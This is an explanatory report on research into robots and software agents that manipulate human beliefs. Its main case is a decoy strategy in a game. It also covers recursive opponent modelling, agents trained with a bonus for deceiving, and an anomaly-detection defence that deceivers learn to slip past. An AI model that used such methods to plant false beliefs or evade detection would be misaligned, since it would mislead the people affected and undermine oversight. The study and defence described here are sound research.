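# Robots that manipulate human beliefs in competitive games: how they do it, what experiments show, and the ethical limits

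## What it means for a robot to manipulate a person's beliefs

A robot can choose its movements to influence what an onlooker believes. Often this helps the onlooker. For example, a search-and-rescue robot can make sure its human teammates see it finish searching a room, so that nobody searches the room again. But the same ability lets a robot mislead people. Competitive games are convenient for studying this because the rules fix what each side gains from the other's mistakes.

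In *Manipulating Mental States Through Physical Action*, Gray and Breazeal (2014) describe such a game, here called the hidden-object game, which they built at the MIT Media Lab. A robot and a person face each other across a room. Each has a football and a cylinder at one end of their own side and a goal area at the other. Each player carries one object to their goal. The robot wins if the objects in the two goals are different, and the person wins if they match. Dividers block each player's view of the other's objects and goal, but the players can see each other on the way across.

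The robot goes first, which is a disadvantage because the second player may see what it has played. In every version of the demonstration, the robot has to get the cylinder into its goal. If it simply carries the cylinder there, the person sees it, plays the cylinder and wins.

Gray and Breazeal ran the game three times, giving the robot a different set of mental-state goals each time. A mental-state goal is a belief that the robot plans to make a particular agent hold or not hold. With no such goal, the robot carried the cylinder in the open. When its goal was that the person should not see the cylinder, it carried the cylinder behind its back. In the third run, it also had the goal that the person should see it carrying the football, so it held the football out in its right hand and kept the cylinder behind its back in its left. The football was a decoy, an object carried in plain view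 to suggest that the robot was playing it.

Let *p* be the probability the person assigns to the cylinder being the object in the robot's goal. The person should play the cylinder if *p* is above one half and the football if it is below. If the robot carries the cylinder openly, *p* rises close to 1 and the robot loses. If it hides the cylinder, *p* stays around one half, so the person guesses and wins half the time. If it uses the decoy, *p* falls towards 0 and the person confidently plays the football, which is the wrong object.

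### Changing a belief by changing the world

Gray and Breazeal stress that the effects of an action on someone else's mental states "are never direct". The robot changes the world, the person perceives the change or fails to, and the person's own reasoning determines what they come to believe. The same is true of communication, since talking, pointing and waving are physical actions too.

A robot's action can fail to change a person's beliefs in two ways. If the robot puts a cup on a table, its own hand may block the person's view, or the person may have a clear view but be looking elsewhere. Gray and Breazeal (2012) point out in *Manipulating Mental States through Physical Action* that people often solve the second problem by moving an object into the line of sight of someone who isn't paying attention. To produce a particular belief, a robot has to predict both whether the person will be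 able to see its action and whether they will be looking. Gray and Breazeal's robot does this by simulating its next movements and checking what the person would see of them.

In this system, "belief" covers only where objects are, what properties they have and who is holding them. The robot assumes a person knows where a red cup is if and only if that person appears to have seen it there. The decoy plan therefore aims for the person to see the football and not the cylinder. The person must then infer that the robot will play the football it is carrying, and choose an object on that basis. Most people can be relied on to do this, but the robot does not model these steps.

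### Orders of belief

To mislead someone on purpose, a robot needs some version of what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and knowledge to another agent and use them to predict what it will do. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner devised the classic test of this ability in 1983. It tests whether a child can attribute to someone else a belief that the child knows is false. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and while he is away his mother moves it to a drawer. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. To answer correctly, the child must predict from Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the cupboard, rather than from the fact that it is in the drawer.

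Wimmer and Perner tested children aged three to nine with two stories of this kind. According to their abstract, available in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* entry, none of the three-to-four-year-olds answered correctly in both stories, compared with 57% of those aged four to six and 86% of those aged six to nine. Poor memory explains little of this, since the four-to-six-year-olds who answered wrongly had forgotten the object's first location in only about a fifth of cases.

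In the next part of the stories, the character with the false belief wants either to tell a friend where the object is or to mislead a rival. Maxi, for example, will send his friend to the cupboard, where he thinks the chocolate is, and his rival to the drawer, where it really is. Children who had passed the first question also got this right 85% of the time. The same belief can lead to an honest or a deceptive answer, depending on the character's goal, and a deceiver with a false belief may accidentally reveal the truth.

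Psychologists disagree about how early children can attribute false beliefs and what passing the standard task proves. Baillargeon, Scott and He (2010) review experiments that record children's spontaneous responses instead of asking them a direct question. These experiments suggest that infants can attribute false beliefs in their second year. Other psychologists doubt that even children who pass the standard task understand false belief, and think they reason only about who has been able to perceive what. If so, those children are doing something similar to what Gray and Breazeal's robot does.

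Maxi's belief about his chocolate is a first-order belief, a belief about the world. A second-order belief is a belief about someone's belief. Dissing and Bolander, in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, continue the series: a belief of order *n* is a belief about another agent's belief of order *n* − 1. They illustrate it with the Sally-Anne story, a simpler version of the false-belief task which, according to Bloom and German (2000), Baron-Cohen and colleagues adapted in 1985 for children with autism. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Now let Sally watch through a window, without Anne noticing. Sally has no false belief any more, but Anne does. She thinks that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket. Dissing and Bolander write B for "believes", with the believer's name attached, so that Anne's mistake becomes

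B<sub>Anne</sub> B<sub>Sally</sub> In(marble, basket).

In the hidden-object game, "the robot is carrying the football" is a first-order belief of the person's. "The robot thinks I have not seen the cylinder" is a second-order one. Gray and Breazeal's robot can represent both sorts, because its model of the person contains a model of the robot in turn. They stop the nesting at two levels, which is enough for a goal such as "the human knows that the robot knows it is carrying X". (Their count leaves out the robot's own mind, in which all of these models sit. Counted from outside, everything moves up by one.)

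### Deception, influence and honest communication

Belief manipulation here means choosing actions so that an observer forms a particular belief, true or false. It isn't inherently sinister. Deception is narrower, and Gray and Breazeal take their definition from *A Theory of Deception*, by the economists Ettinger and Jehiel, which defines it as "the process by which actions are chosen to manipulate beliefs" to profit from the resulting mistaken inferences.

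The two conditions that matter here are that the person is mistaken and that the robot gains an advantage. The decoy meets both. Hiding the cylinder without a decoy is a less clear case, because the person knows that they don't know what the robot played. Hiding it raises the robot's chance of winning from zero to about one half without causing the person to believe anything false.

The definition also depends on why the deceiver chose the action, so a decoy that fools nobody is still part of an attempt at deception. A false belief can also arise without deception. Cohen (2020), in *Manipulation and Deception*, imagines Paul, who works on Mary's emotions so that she will like him. Mary forms some false beliefs as a result, but Paul did not intend them. Cohen classes this as manipulation that causes false beliefs and argues that many cases traditionally classed as deception are of this type.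 Similarly, a robot might turn towards a shelf and happen to block someone's view of the cylinder. The person may well draw the wrong conclusion, but the robot did not turn in order to cause it.

*A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) calls a robot's way of acting influential if the robot's expected total reward is higher than under its original way of acting and the person behaves differently from their own baseline. This definition does not involve beliefs. In the paper's running example, an autonomous car nudges into a lane so that the human driver slows down. The driver may understand what the car is doing and yield for that reason. In the hidden-object game, plain concealment and the decoy both count as influence when compared with carrying the object openly, but only the decoy relies on a false belief,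 so evidence that a robot can influence people does not by itself show that it can deceive them.

Gray and Breazeal treat honest communication and deception as two uses of the same skill. When the robot and the person have compatible goals, changing the person's mental state is communication, or maintaining common ground (what both sides know they share), but when their goals conflict, it becomes deception. Gray and Breazeal say they chose a competitive game because it exercises the whole system in a simple setting. In a cooperative demonstration, the robot would have corrected an overloaded person's mistaken belief, which was harder to stage repeatably in a laboratory.

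This account of the mechanism seems right, since the planner that hides the cylinder could just as well display it. But whether goals align is a somewhat rough test for deception. A white lie may suit both parties and still plant a false belief, and an opponent may tell the truth because it is discouraging. It is safer to keep to the two conditions of error and advantage, and to treat conflicting goals as the usual circumstance in which a robot has reason to meet them.

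### Three kinds of robot deception

Philosophers commonly define deception by the deceiver's intentions and beliefs, but whether robots have either is disputed. In *Robot Betrayal*, the ethicist Danaher avoids this problem by defining deception in terms of signals. On his account, a robot deceives when it uses a signal, such as speech or a humanlike cue, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and this serves an ulterior end, either the robot's own or a third party's. In the hidden-object game, the third parties are Gray and Breazeal, who wrote the robot's mental-state goals.

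Danaher then sorts robot deception by what the signal is about.

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A diagnostic robot that gives a false impression of your health, to tempt you into treatment you do not need, is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks. Critics of social robots have this in mind when they object to machines that cry or express concern.
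- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or inner state that the robot has. A robot might turn its eyes away from you while a concealed camera goes on recording.

Danaher thinks the second kind is mostly not deception and that the third is the most serious.

The hidden-object game fits mainly under the first heading, because the robot's plan concerns the location of a cylinder, which is part of the outside world even when it is behind the robot's back. But the person needs to know which object the robot is going to play, and that is a fact about the robot. By holding up the football, the robot suggests that it will play it, while hiding the cylinder that it actually plans to play. The robot also does not reveal that it can work out what the person can see, which is probably its most surprising ability.

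Danaher's definition requires a broken expectation, but people playing a competitive game may expect feints. A poker player, for example, has no complaint when an opponent bluffs. Whether the decoy violates a norm therefore depends on what the person believed before the game about robots' abilities.

### The second-order awareness problem

Whether the decoy works also depends on what the person thinks about the robot. We call the resulting difficulty the second-order awareness problem. The label is ours; researchers speak of second-order theory of mind or second-order mental models. The problem has two parts.

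First, the robot must model what the person thinks of it. The person is watching the robot to work out what it knows and what it is trying to do, and the robot's plan has to allow for that. MIT Media Lab's *Mental State Manipulation*, the project page for this research, describes a robot that uses the fact that the human is inferring the robot's internal states to predict how its actions will change the human's view of it.

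Second, the model goes out of date when the person starts to suspect a trick. Suppose the person considers two types of robot, a plain one that plays whatever it shows and a trickster that plays the other object. Let *q* be the probability they give to the trickster, and suppose that both types are equally likely to show the football. When the person sees a football crossing the room, the probability that the cylinder is in play is *q*. The decoy wins while *q* is below one half, but once *q* rises above one half, the person plays the cylinder and the decoy loses. A robot that carried the cylinder in full view would then win, because the person would take the cylinder for a decoy.

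In both cases the person has seen a football and has not seen a cylinder. A robot that tracks only what the person has seen cannot tell the cases apart, so it will make the same move in each. To choose well, it needs second-order awareness, which means also tracking what the person believes about the robot, including whether they suspect that someone is shaping their beliefs.

Gray and Breazeal's study offers slight evidence of this, from written comments that were analysed informally. Three people who had watched the decoy version could no longer decide which object to play after a second video revealed the hidden hand, because they now imagined further trickery. Even one such opponent would have given the robot trouble. Gray and Breazeal acknowledge that their robot cannot model any mental state missing from its own repertoire. That repertoire consists of knowledge about objects and agents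 in the room, so it does not include doubt about a rival's motives.

Ettinger and Jehiel's theory suggests why the first deception succeeds. Their players have only coarse knowledge of an opponent's strategy. *Towards a theory of deception*, an earlier working paper, explains that players know how others behave on average across a group of situations and adopt the simplest theory that fits. Someone who has watched robots carry things will expect a robot to put down the thing it is holding, which is correct on average. The decoy exploits the one situation where that expectation is wrong. A person who has discovered the trick no longer groups that situation with the others.

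## Theory: the gain from modelling what an opponent believes about you

The hidden-object game is simple enough to show in numbers what second-order awareness is worth. From here on, let *q* be the chance that the person plays the object they see in the robot's hand. (Earlier, *q* was the chance the person gave to the robot being a trickster. Someone who always acts on that suspicion has a *q* of 1 in the new sense while the suspicion is below one half, and a *q* of 0 once it is above.)

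The robot can cross the room in three ways.

| What the robot does | The robot wins if the person | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy: shows one object and plays the other | plays the object they see | *q* |
| Open carrying: plays the object it shows | plays the other object | 1 − *q* |
| Hides both objects | guesses wrong | ½ |

The last figure holds if the robot tosses a coin to decide which object to play. In the demonstrations it had to play the cylinder, so its chance was one half only if the person did not know this and favoured neither object.

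The robot should use the decoy when *q* is above one half and carry its object openly when *q* is below one half. If *q* is 0.9, for example, the decoy wins nine games in ten and open carrying wins one, while if *q* is 0.2, the decoy wins two and open carrying wins eight. Hiding both objects never beats the better of these two strategies, but its success does not depend on *q*, so it suits a robot that does not know what the person believes about it.

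The gain from tracking *q* depends on how much people differ. Suppose seven people in ten always act on what they see and three always do the opposite. A robot that cannot tell them apart does best by using the decoy every time, and it wins 70% of its games. One that could tell them apart would use the decoy against the first group and carry openly against the second, and would win every game. Second-order awareness therefore adds 30 percentage points. It would add 50 points if people divided evenly, and nothing if everyone took the display at face value, because the decoy would then always be right. Gray and Breazeal's robot could therefore do without it as long as it played only trusting newcomers.

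### An opponent who has worked it out

A careful opponent will adjust *q* to the robot's habits. Let *d* be the chance that the robot uses the decoy rather than carrying its object openly. The robot then wins with probability

*dq* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *q*).

If the person knows that *d* is above one half, they can always play the opposite of what they see, and the robot's chance of winning falls to 1 − *d*. If they know that *d* is below one half, they can always play what they see, and the robot's chance falls to *d*. Either way, the robot wins less than half its games. When *d* is one half, the robot's chance is one half for every *q*, so the person cannot lower it. Similarly, a person with a *q* of one half holds the robot to one half whatever the robot does. Game theorists call one half the value of this game, the result each side can secure however well the other plays.

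At *d* = ½, seeing the football in the robot's hand gives the person no information, since the cylinder is as likely to be in play as if the person had seen nothing. Showing an object then has the same effect as hiding both. The ability to hide an object therefore guarantees the robot one half against any opponent, but the robot can do better only if its opponent is predictable.

### Simulated players

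In practice most players are predictable to some degree. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) uses simulated players to measure how much a player gains from this predictability by modelling the opponent more deeply. The aim was to test the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis, which holds that social reasoning evolved because it helped individuals outwit one another.

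The players competed in four games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The first was rock-paper-scissors. The second has five options, each beaten by exactly one other. The third, rock-paper-scissors-lizard-Spock, also has five options, but each is beaten by two others. In the fourth, Limited Bidding, each player has five tokens worth one to five and bids one per round. The higher bid wins the round, and each token can be used only once. Perfectly rational players would choose at random in all four games and break even in the long run.

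De Weerd and colleagues call the player under study "he" and his opponent "she". A zero-order player only remembers what she has done. If she has mostly played paper, he plays scissors. A first-order player puts himself in her place: he has mostly played paper himself, so he expects her to answer with scissors, and he plays rock. A second-order player supposes that she is reasoning about him in this way. She has mostly played paper, so she will expect scissors from him and play rock, and he plays paper. (These orders run one behind the orders of belief. A first-order player already holds second-order beliefs, because he has beliefs about what she believes.)

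The same levels of reasoning apply in the hidden-object game. A zero-order person acts on what they see, so a first-order robot uses the decoy. A second-order person does the opposite of what they see suggests, so a third-order robot carries its object openly. To an onlooker, this move looks the same as that of a robot with no theory of mind.

Each order of theory of mind produces a prediction of the opponent's next move, and the player has a confidence *c*, between 0 and 1, in that prediction. If his memory gives her a chance *b*(*a*) of playing move *a*, his combined belief is

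(1 − *c*) *b*(*a*) + *c* for the predicted move, and (1 − *c*) *b*(*a*) for every other move.

In one of the paper's examples, a player predicts from memory that his opponent will play rock with probability 50%, paper with 30% and scissors with 20%, which alone would lead him to play paper. But he also thinks she expects him to play rock with probability 40%, paper with 50% and scissors with 10%, and her best reply to that is paper. He has a confidence of 0.9 in this second prediction, so his combined belief becomes 5% rock, 93% paper and 2% scissors, and he plays scissors instead.

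After each round, a player's confidence in an order of theory of mind moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 if that order's prediction was right and towards 0 if it was wrong. This fraction is the player's learning speed, which also determines how quickly he forgets old moves. He gains confidence in a higher order only when it correctly predicts a move that no lower order predicted. Every player begins with no confidence in theory of mind, so even one who can use the highest order at first plays like a zero-order player.

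De Weerd and colleagues set each player against an opponent one order below for 20 consecutive games, or 50 in Limited Bidding. First-order players clearly beat zero-order players, and second-order players beat first-order players by a slightly smaller margin. In rock-paper-scissors, a first-order player with a learning speed above 0.1 always came out ahead, and won almost every round when both players learned fast, because a fast learner reacts strongly to the last move and is easy to predict. Third-order players did only slightly better than second-order ones. A fourth-order player beat a third-order one at rock-paper-scissors only if the fourth-order player learned faster.

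An earlier paper, *Higher-order social cognition in rock-paper-scissors*, also by de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, reports scores on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to 1 (winning every game). Its players chose their moves with some randomness. The first-order player's best average was 0.9 in rock-paper-scissors but only 0.3 in the lizard-Spock game, where an opponent has two equally good replies to any move and is harder to predict. The third-order player stayed below 0.3 in rock-paper-scissors even under the best conditions.

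De Weerd and colleagues attribute the small gain from third-order reasoning to how the second-order opponent reacts. At first, both players find that first-order predictions work, and then that second-order ones do. Once the third-order player starts acting on second-order reasoning, all his opponent's predictions fail, so she loses confidence in them and returns to zero-order play. He tries to exploit this by playing as a first-order player, which she can recognise, so her confidence returns and she changes strategy again. She never understands what he is doing, but her constant switching makes her hard to model. Having only three possible moves is not the main reason for the small gain, since the same pattern appeared in the game with five.

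A game this simple also gives a robot less reason to build a very elaborate model of the person. Further experiments by de Weerd and colleagues suggested that in rock-paper-scissors, a player gains more from remembering the opponent's past moves than from representing her mental states, although in Limited Bidding theory of mind gave a benefit that memory could not. The hidden-object game has only two options, so a robot that played it many times against the same person might do well just by counting how often they played the object they saw, but it would have no past moves to count in the first game.

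### Planning to change a belief

The players in these simulations predict an opponent's next move but do not try to change what the opponent thinks. To plant a false belief and benefit from it later, a player must account for the opponent's reasoning when it plans.

The usual mathematical tool for planning with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner assigns a probability to each state the world might be in, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after every observation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the task. In an interactive POMDP, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in 2005, the hidden state also includes the other agent's *type*, meaning its goals and beliefs. Since some of those beliefs may be about the planner, the definition is recursive, and the modeller has to choose a depth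 at which to stop.

Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, stop it at level −1, where an agent does not model anyone. A level-0 agent assumes that others are at level −1 and works out what they are after from their moves. In general, an agent at level *k* assumes that the other is at level *k* − 1. When it sees a move, it updates by

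P(type | all moves so far) ∝ P(latest move | type) × P(type | earlier moves).

A level-1 agent can simulate a level-0 agent's whole calculation, including this update, so it can predict what each of its own possible moves will lead the other to believe. Its influence on the other's next action is the product of three effects: that of its behaviour on the other's belief, that of the belief on the other's plan, and that of the plan on the action. If any of these is zero, the manipulation fails. The first is zero when a person is not looking at the robot, and the second is zero when a person has decided to choose a move by tossing a coin.

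Alon and colleagues call a policy deceptive if it meets three conditions. It must benefit the deceiver at least as much as any alternative, make the victim consider some false type at least as likely as the true one for part of the game, and lead the victim to act in the deceiver's favour. These conditions fit the two used in this report, error and advantage, but also require the deception to work.

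### The row-and-column game

The clearest example is a twelve-round game for two players. Chance selects one of two payoff tables at the start. In each round, one player picks a row while the other picks a column. The numbers in the tables are what the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
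| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player does not. Nobody learns their winnings until the end, so the column player's only evidence about the game is which rows the row player picks.

Start with an informed row player at level −1, who assumes that the columns come up at random. In Game 1 the top row is worth 2 on average and the bottom row two thirds, so this player picks the top row. In Game 2 it is the other way round. A level-0 column player can use this. The top row indicates Game 1, where the middle column costs nothing, and the bottom row indicates Game 2, where the left column costs nothing. (The paper's text swaps the names of these two columns; the ones given here follow from its payoff tables.)

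A level-1 row player exploits that inference. In Game 1 it opens with the bottom row, as an honest player would in Game 2. The column player draws the wrong conclusion, switches to the left column and loses 4. The bottom row is a false signal, like the football in the robot's right hand. The row player loses nothing by choosing it as long as the deception works, because both rows earn it 4 in the left column. In the simulations, the players' rewards differed by 7 points on average, compared with 8 in a round of completely successful deception.

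A level-2 column player expects this trick. It takes the bottom row as a sign of Game 1 and picks the right-hand column, so the row player loses 2. The level-1 row player cannot explain these choices. Because all the players sometimes pick a worse option at random, it attributes them to chance and continues to believe that the column player is deceived. Its model of the column player's beliefs is now out of date, which is the second part of the second-order awareness problem, and this lowers its payoff in every round.

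In a second game, the deceiver creates a false belief about its own mind. In each of twelve rounds, a sender offers a receiver a share of one unit of money, and neither gets anything if the receiver refuses. The receiver knows that some senders raise their offers after a refusal, while others make random offers whatever the receiver does. A level-1 sender pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly high offer, which a selfish sender would be unlikely to make, and then drops to low ones. The low offers do not expose it, because a random sender is equally likely to make any offer. The receiver sees no point in refusing, so it accepts. The sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. A robot could profit in the same way from people who think it is a simple machine that does not react to them.

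### A defence for the outmatched player

An agent at level *k* can only model opponents up to level *k* − 1, so it cannot work out what a deceiver above that level is doing. But it can notice that the opponent's behaviour doesn't fit any of its models. Alon and colleagues use this mismatch as the basis for a defence called ℵ-IPOMDP (pronounced "aleph-IPOMDP").

The defended player runs two tests on every type of opponent it can model. The first checks whether the opponent's moves so far look typical of that type. For a sender who claims to be random, the paper uses gzip, a file-compression program, because repeated low offers compress more than truly random ones would. The second checks whether the player's total winnings are within the range it should expect against that type. If a type fails either test, the player rules it out for the rest of the game. Once no types are left, the player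 switches to a policy that does not depend on its beliefs about the opponent.

In the row-and-column game, this policy is to pick the row whose worst outcome is least bad. In Game 1 that is the top row, where the payoff is never below 0, while the bottom row can lose 2. The level-1 row player goes back to playing honestly, the level-2 column player answers with the middle column, and from then on neither side gains anything. In the offer game, the policy is to refuse every offer from that point on. This hurts the receiver too, but a sender who knows about it has a reason not to provoke it. With one choice of settings, the defence cut the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's by more than 40%.

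The deception continues, however, because a sender that can simulate the receiver can also simulate the tests, and it learns to vary its offers just enough to pass them.

False alarms also lose the receiver money. Strict tests flag a sender that really is random, and the receiver then refuses everything. Since a random sender does not react to refusals, the receiver just loses money it could have had. Against one of the deceivers, some settings cut the receiver's winnings by more than half compared with having no defence. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings, and none was best against every kind of sender. They compare an oversensitive alarm to paranoia. The alarm can also go off against an opponent who is simpler than expected, because an agent at level *k* models only opponents at level *k* − 1.

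In the hidden-object game, the equivalent defence is for the person to guess by tossing a coin as soon as the robot's behaviour stops making sense. This limits any robot to a one-half chance of winning, however deeply it reasons. But if the robot was carrying its real object in the open, the person has given up a certain win for an even chance. A person needs the coin only if they don't know how often the robot uses decoys, because someone who knew could always do at least as well by trusting or reversing what they saw.

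### Learning to mislead

The deceivers described so far calculate their deception during play. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022), in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, instead trained software agents to deceive. In their game, Rescue the General, players have secret roles, as in party games such as Werewolf. In the main scenario, four blue players try to drag a general to the edge of the map, one red player tries to find and shoot him, and one green player harvests trees. The blue players do not know who is on their side.

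During training, the red player received a bonus for actions that would mislead the others about its role. The bonus is −log ρ, where ρ is the probability that a player with red's true role would take the action, divided by the action's average probability over all the roles an observer considers possible. Suppose an observer thinks the player is equally likely to be red or blue. An action that red players take 80% of the time and blue players 20% gives a ρ of 1.6 and a penalty of about 0.47, using natural logarithms. If the percentages are reversed, ρ is 0.4 and the bonus is about 0.92. Trying to mislead someone who already knows red's role earns almost nothing, because their belief will hardly change.

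The calculation uses red's estimate of what the observer thinks red has seen. If red shoots towards the general and the observer thinks red knows the general is there, the shot gives red away. If the observer thinks red has not seen the general, the shot may look harmless. Aitchison and colleagues stop at second-order theory of mind, citing the finding that deeper levels add little. They report that, with the bonus, the deceiver successfully deceived the other agents and got better results.

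Aitchison and colleagues need the part of the program that estimates other players' beliefs only to calculate the bonus, so they discard it after training. Gray and Breazeal's robot had a written goal that the person should see the football, which anyone inspecting the program could find. An agent trained with the bonus can mislead without any such goal in the program that runs.

### What these models assume about people

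These results all depend on how the programmers designed the victim. Alon and colleagues' agents reason to a fixed depth and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, using exact probabilities for what each type of opponent would do. They know which payoffs are possible, though not always which ones apply, and how random the others' choices are. De Weerd and colleagues' players learn more crudely, and each assumes that its opponent learns at the same speed as it does. This assumption did little harm in rock-paper-scissors. In Limited Bidding, first-order players did best when it was true, but they usually won even when it was false.

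Knowing the possible payoffs is a fair assumption in the hidden-object game, where the rules fix who wins, though a person may care more about finding out what the robot can do than about winning. Exact probabilities are harder to defend, because someone who has never played against a robot has no record of how trickster robots behave. It is also doubtful that people reason to a fixed depth. Experiments are needed to find out how deeply they reason about a software opponent, and the same person may reason further after one surprise. Finally, the less sophisticated victims in Alon and colleagues' simulations cannot consider that they are being deceived, whereas most people readily think of this.

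The models leave out some influences on people. In their editors' note to the theory-of-mind workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026) point out that human reasoning is not purely logical and that trust, reputation and the risk of physical harm all shape it. Each of these may affect a person facing a robot across a room. The simulated players also see every move they are supposed to see, so the models don't account for a person looking away at the wrong moment.

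Simulations can therefore show that modelling an opponent more deeply helps when the opponent reasons in a specified way, and roughly how much, but not how many people will trust the football when they first see it or what those people will do after losing a game because of it. They might reverse their choice, choose at random or refuse to play again, and the robot's best move is different in each case.

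## Working systems: how a robot picks actions by predicting what a person will see

A person in a room can miss a robot's move, unlike the simulated players in the last section. Gray and Breazeal's robot therefore tests its movements on a virtual copy of itself and uses a model of the person to predict what they would see at each moment. It then performs the first sequence of actions that produces, in the model, the beliefs its programmers specified.

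### Modelling a person with a copy of the robot

When the robot detects another agent, it makes a new copy of its own world-modelling system to represent that agent. It works out what the agent should be able to see from its position and gives the copy only that information. If a screen hides a cup from a person but not from the robot, the robot adds the cup to its own model of the world but not to the copy that represents the person.

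The copies can do everything the original can, including make copies, so the model of the person contains a model of the robot. Without the two-level limit, this nesting would continue forever.

Gray and Breazeal call the approach "self-as-simulator". Its main advantage is that the robot's inferences about a person are already in a form it can use to choose its own actions. In earlier versions of the system, the robot watched a person, worked out what they were trying to do, and only then acted. The new version also predicts how the robot's own presence and movements will change what the person believes.

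### A virtual robot that runs ahead

The robot makes these predictions by copying its whole behaviour system and giving the copy a virtual body that isn't connected to the real sensors or motors. This virtual robot starts with everything in the real robot's current model, including its models of other agents and the models inside those.

The real robot updates its systems 30 times a second. The virtual robot updates as fast as the processor allows, with a virtual clock that advances by a thirtieth of a second with each update, and its joints move faster. It can therefore finish an action, and show what the person would then believe, before the real robot has moved.

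The virtual robot has no real objects to pick up. Instead of building a full physics simulation, Gray and Breazeal reuse two rules that the real robot needs anyway because its sensors often lose track of objects. The robot assumes that an object stays where it was last seen until new information contradicts this, and that an object in its hand moves with the hand. When the virtual hand closes on a toy, the toy's recorded position follows the hand, and when the hand opens, the toy stays where it is. The sensors have to be disconnected for this to work, or the toy would jump back to its real position as soon as the virtual hand let go.

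The virtual body matters because whether the person sees the cylinder depends on exactly how the robot is turned and where its arm is. Earlier software could plan to change nested beliefs, for example in a simulated school, but its programmers had to specify what each action would make the other characters believe. Gray and Breazeal's robot works this out from lines of sight, so it can also discover effects nobody intended.

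### The search for a plan

The search works as follows.

1. Start with an empty list of failed sequences.
2. Set the virtual robot to the real robot's current state and its clock to zero.
3. At each tick of the clock, continue the action in progress. If there is none, begin a relevant action that the search has not yet explored.
4. Check the modelled beliefs against the goals. If they meet the goals, stop and return the sequence of actions. If a goal has failed, add the sequence to the failed list and go back to step 2.
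5. If the simulation reaches its time limit, try another sequence. If no sequences are left, report failure.

The robot builds the tree of possible action sequences as it searches instead of listing them all in advance, because each action changes what it can do next. For example, it can grab a suitable object within reach only if it has a free hand.

In the decoy version of the hidden-object game, the robot must deliver the cylinder unseen and let the person see the football. The virtual robot might first try picking up the cylinder and carrying it in front of its body. While the virtual robot is behind the divider, the model of the person does not change. Once it comes out, the person would have a clear view of the cylinder, so the model of the person gains the belief that the robot is carrying it. The goal of delivering the cylinder unseen has failed, so the robot abandons this branch.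 Gray and Breazeal show such a moment in an image that overlays a green virtual robot on the real room, with a red arrow marking the failed goal.

In another branch, the robot might carry the cylinder behind its back and leave the football where it is. The cylinder stays hidden, but the person never sees the football, so this plan also falls short, though it would be enough in the version without a decoy. The decoy plan, a third branch, hides the cylinder and shows the person the football. The robot achieves the football goal as soon as the person can see the football, but the cylinder has to stay hidden all the way across. If it does, the search ends and the real robot carries out the plan.

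The robot stops searching at the first plan that succeeds, so it does not look for the most convincing one. It also has no measure of persuasiveness. A plan that shows the person the football for a moment may count as much as one that keeps it in view throughout, even though a person might well find one more persuasive.

### Whose belief, and about what

Gray and Breazeal give every mental-state goal a path through the robot's nested models of minds, to specify which model should contain the belief. If there are two people in the room, the robot has a model of each, and each of these contains a model of the other. The path distinguishes getting the first person to believe something from getting the second person to believe that the first believes it. For "the person believes the robot is carrying the football", the path leads to the model of the person. For "the person believes the robot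 knows it is carrying the football", the path continues to the model of the robot inside the model of the person.

A robot can achieve the first goal without the second. If someone slips the football into a bag on the robot's back while the person watches, the person will believe that the robot is carrying the football, but not that the robot knows this. To achieve the second goal as well, the robot would have to let the person see it look in the bag.

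In the hidden-object game, a plan that achieves the first-order goal also achieves the second-order one, because the robot always knows what is in its hands and anyone who sees it holding a football will assume that it knows. The goals for the demonstration cover only what the person sees the robot carrying, which is first-order. The display of the robot's planning also includes the person's belief about what the robot knows, which is second-order, but the robot could have found the same decoy without any second-order goals. The demonstration therefore shows that the robot can plan around what a person sees, but it does not test whether nested beliefs help it to win.

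### What the simulation leaves out

Simulated actions always succeed. The virtual robot never drops the cylinder or bumps into a divider, so the robot cannot account for the risk of failure when it chooses a plan.

The simulation also takes too much computation for long plans, so Gray and Breazeal aim at periods of up to 60 seconds. They argue that this limit matters little because it isn't worth working out the exact hand movement for a situation that might arise tomorrow. They suggest adding a more abstract planner for the long term and simple rules for easy cases, such as telling a partner something when standing nearby. The robot would then need the full simulation only when the rules failed.

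Another limit, mentioned earlier, is that the robot can model only mental states that it has itself. Gray and Breazeal reply that other mental states would be of no direct use to the robot, because they would have no meaning for its behaviour. This argument is more convincing for a robot that helps people than for one whose opponent may become suspicious.

### Learning what misleads a seeker

A robot can also find out by experiment what misleads a person, instead of calculating what the person will see. *Acting Deceptively*, by Wagner and Arkin, gives the example of a valuable robot on a military base that the enemy is about to overrun. An enemy soldier is looking for the robot, which can hide in the left, centre or right corridor. According to Gray and Breazeal, the hiding robot first tests what visible evidence, such as tracks on the ground, makes a seeker check a particular place. It then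 produces that evidence and hides somewhere else.

Wagner and Arkin represent the deception with two tables of payoffs. In their example, the soldier scores 10 for finding the robot and −10 for failing to find it. If the robot is in the left corridor, the soldier scores 10 in the true table for searching there. But muddy tracks leading to the centre corridor make the soldier act on a different table, in which searching the centre scores 10. The robot has to choose a false signal that will make the soldier act on the table the robot needs.

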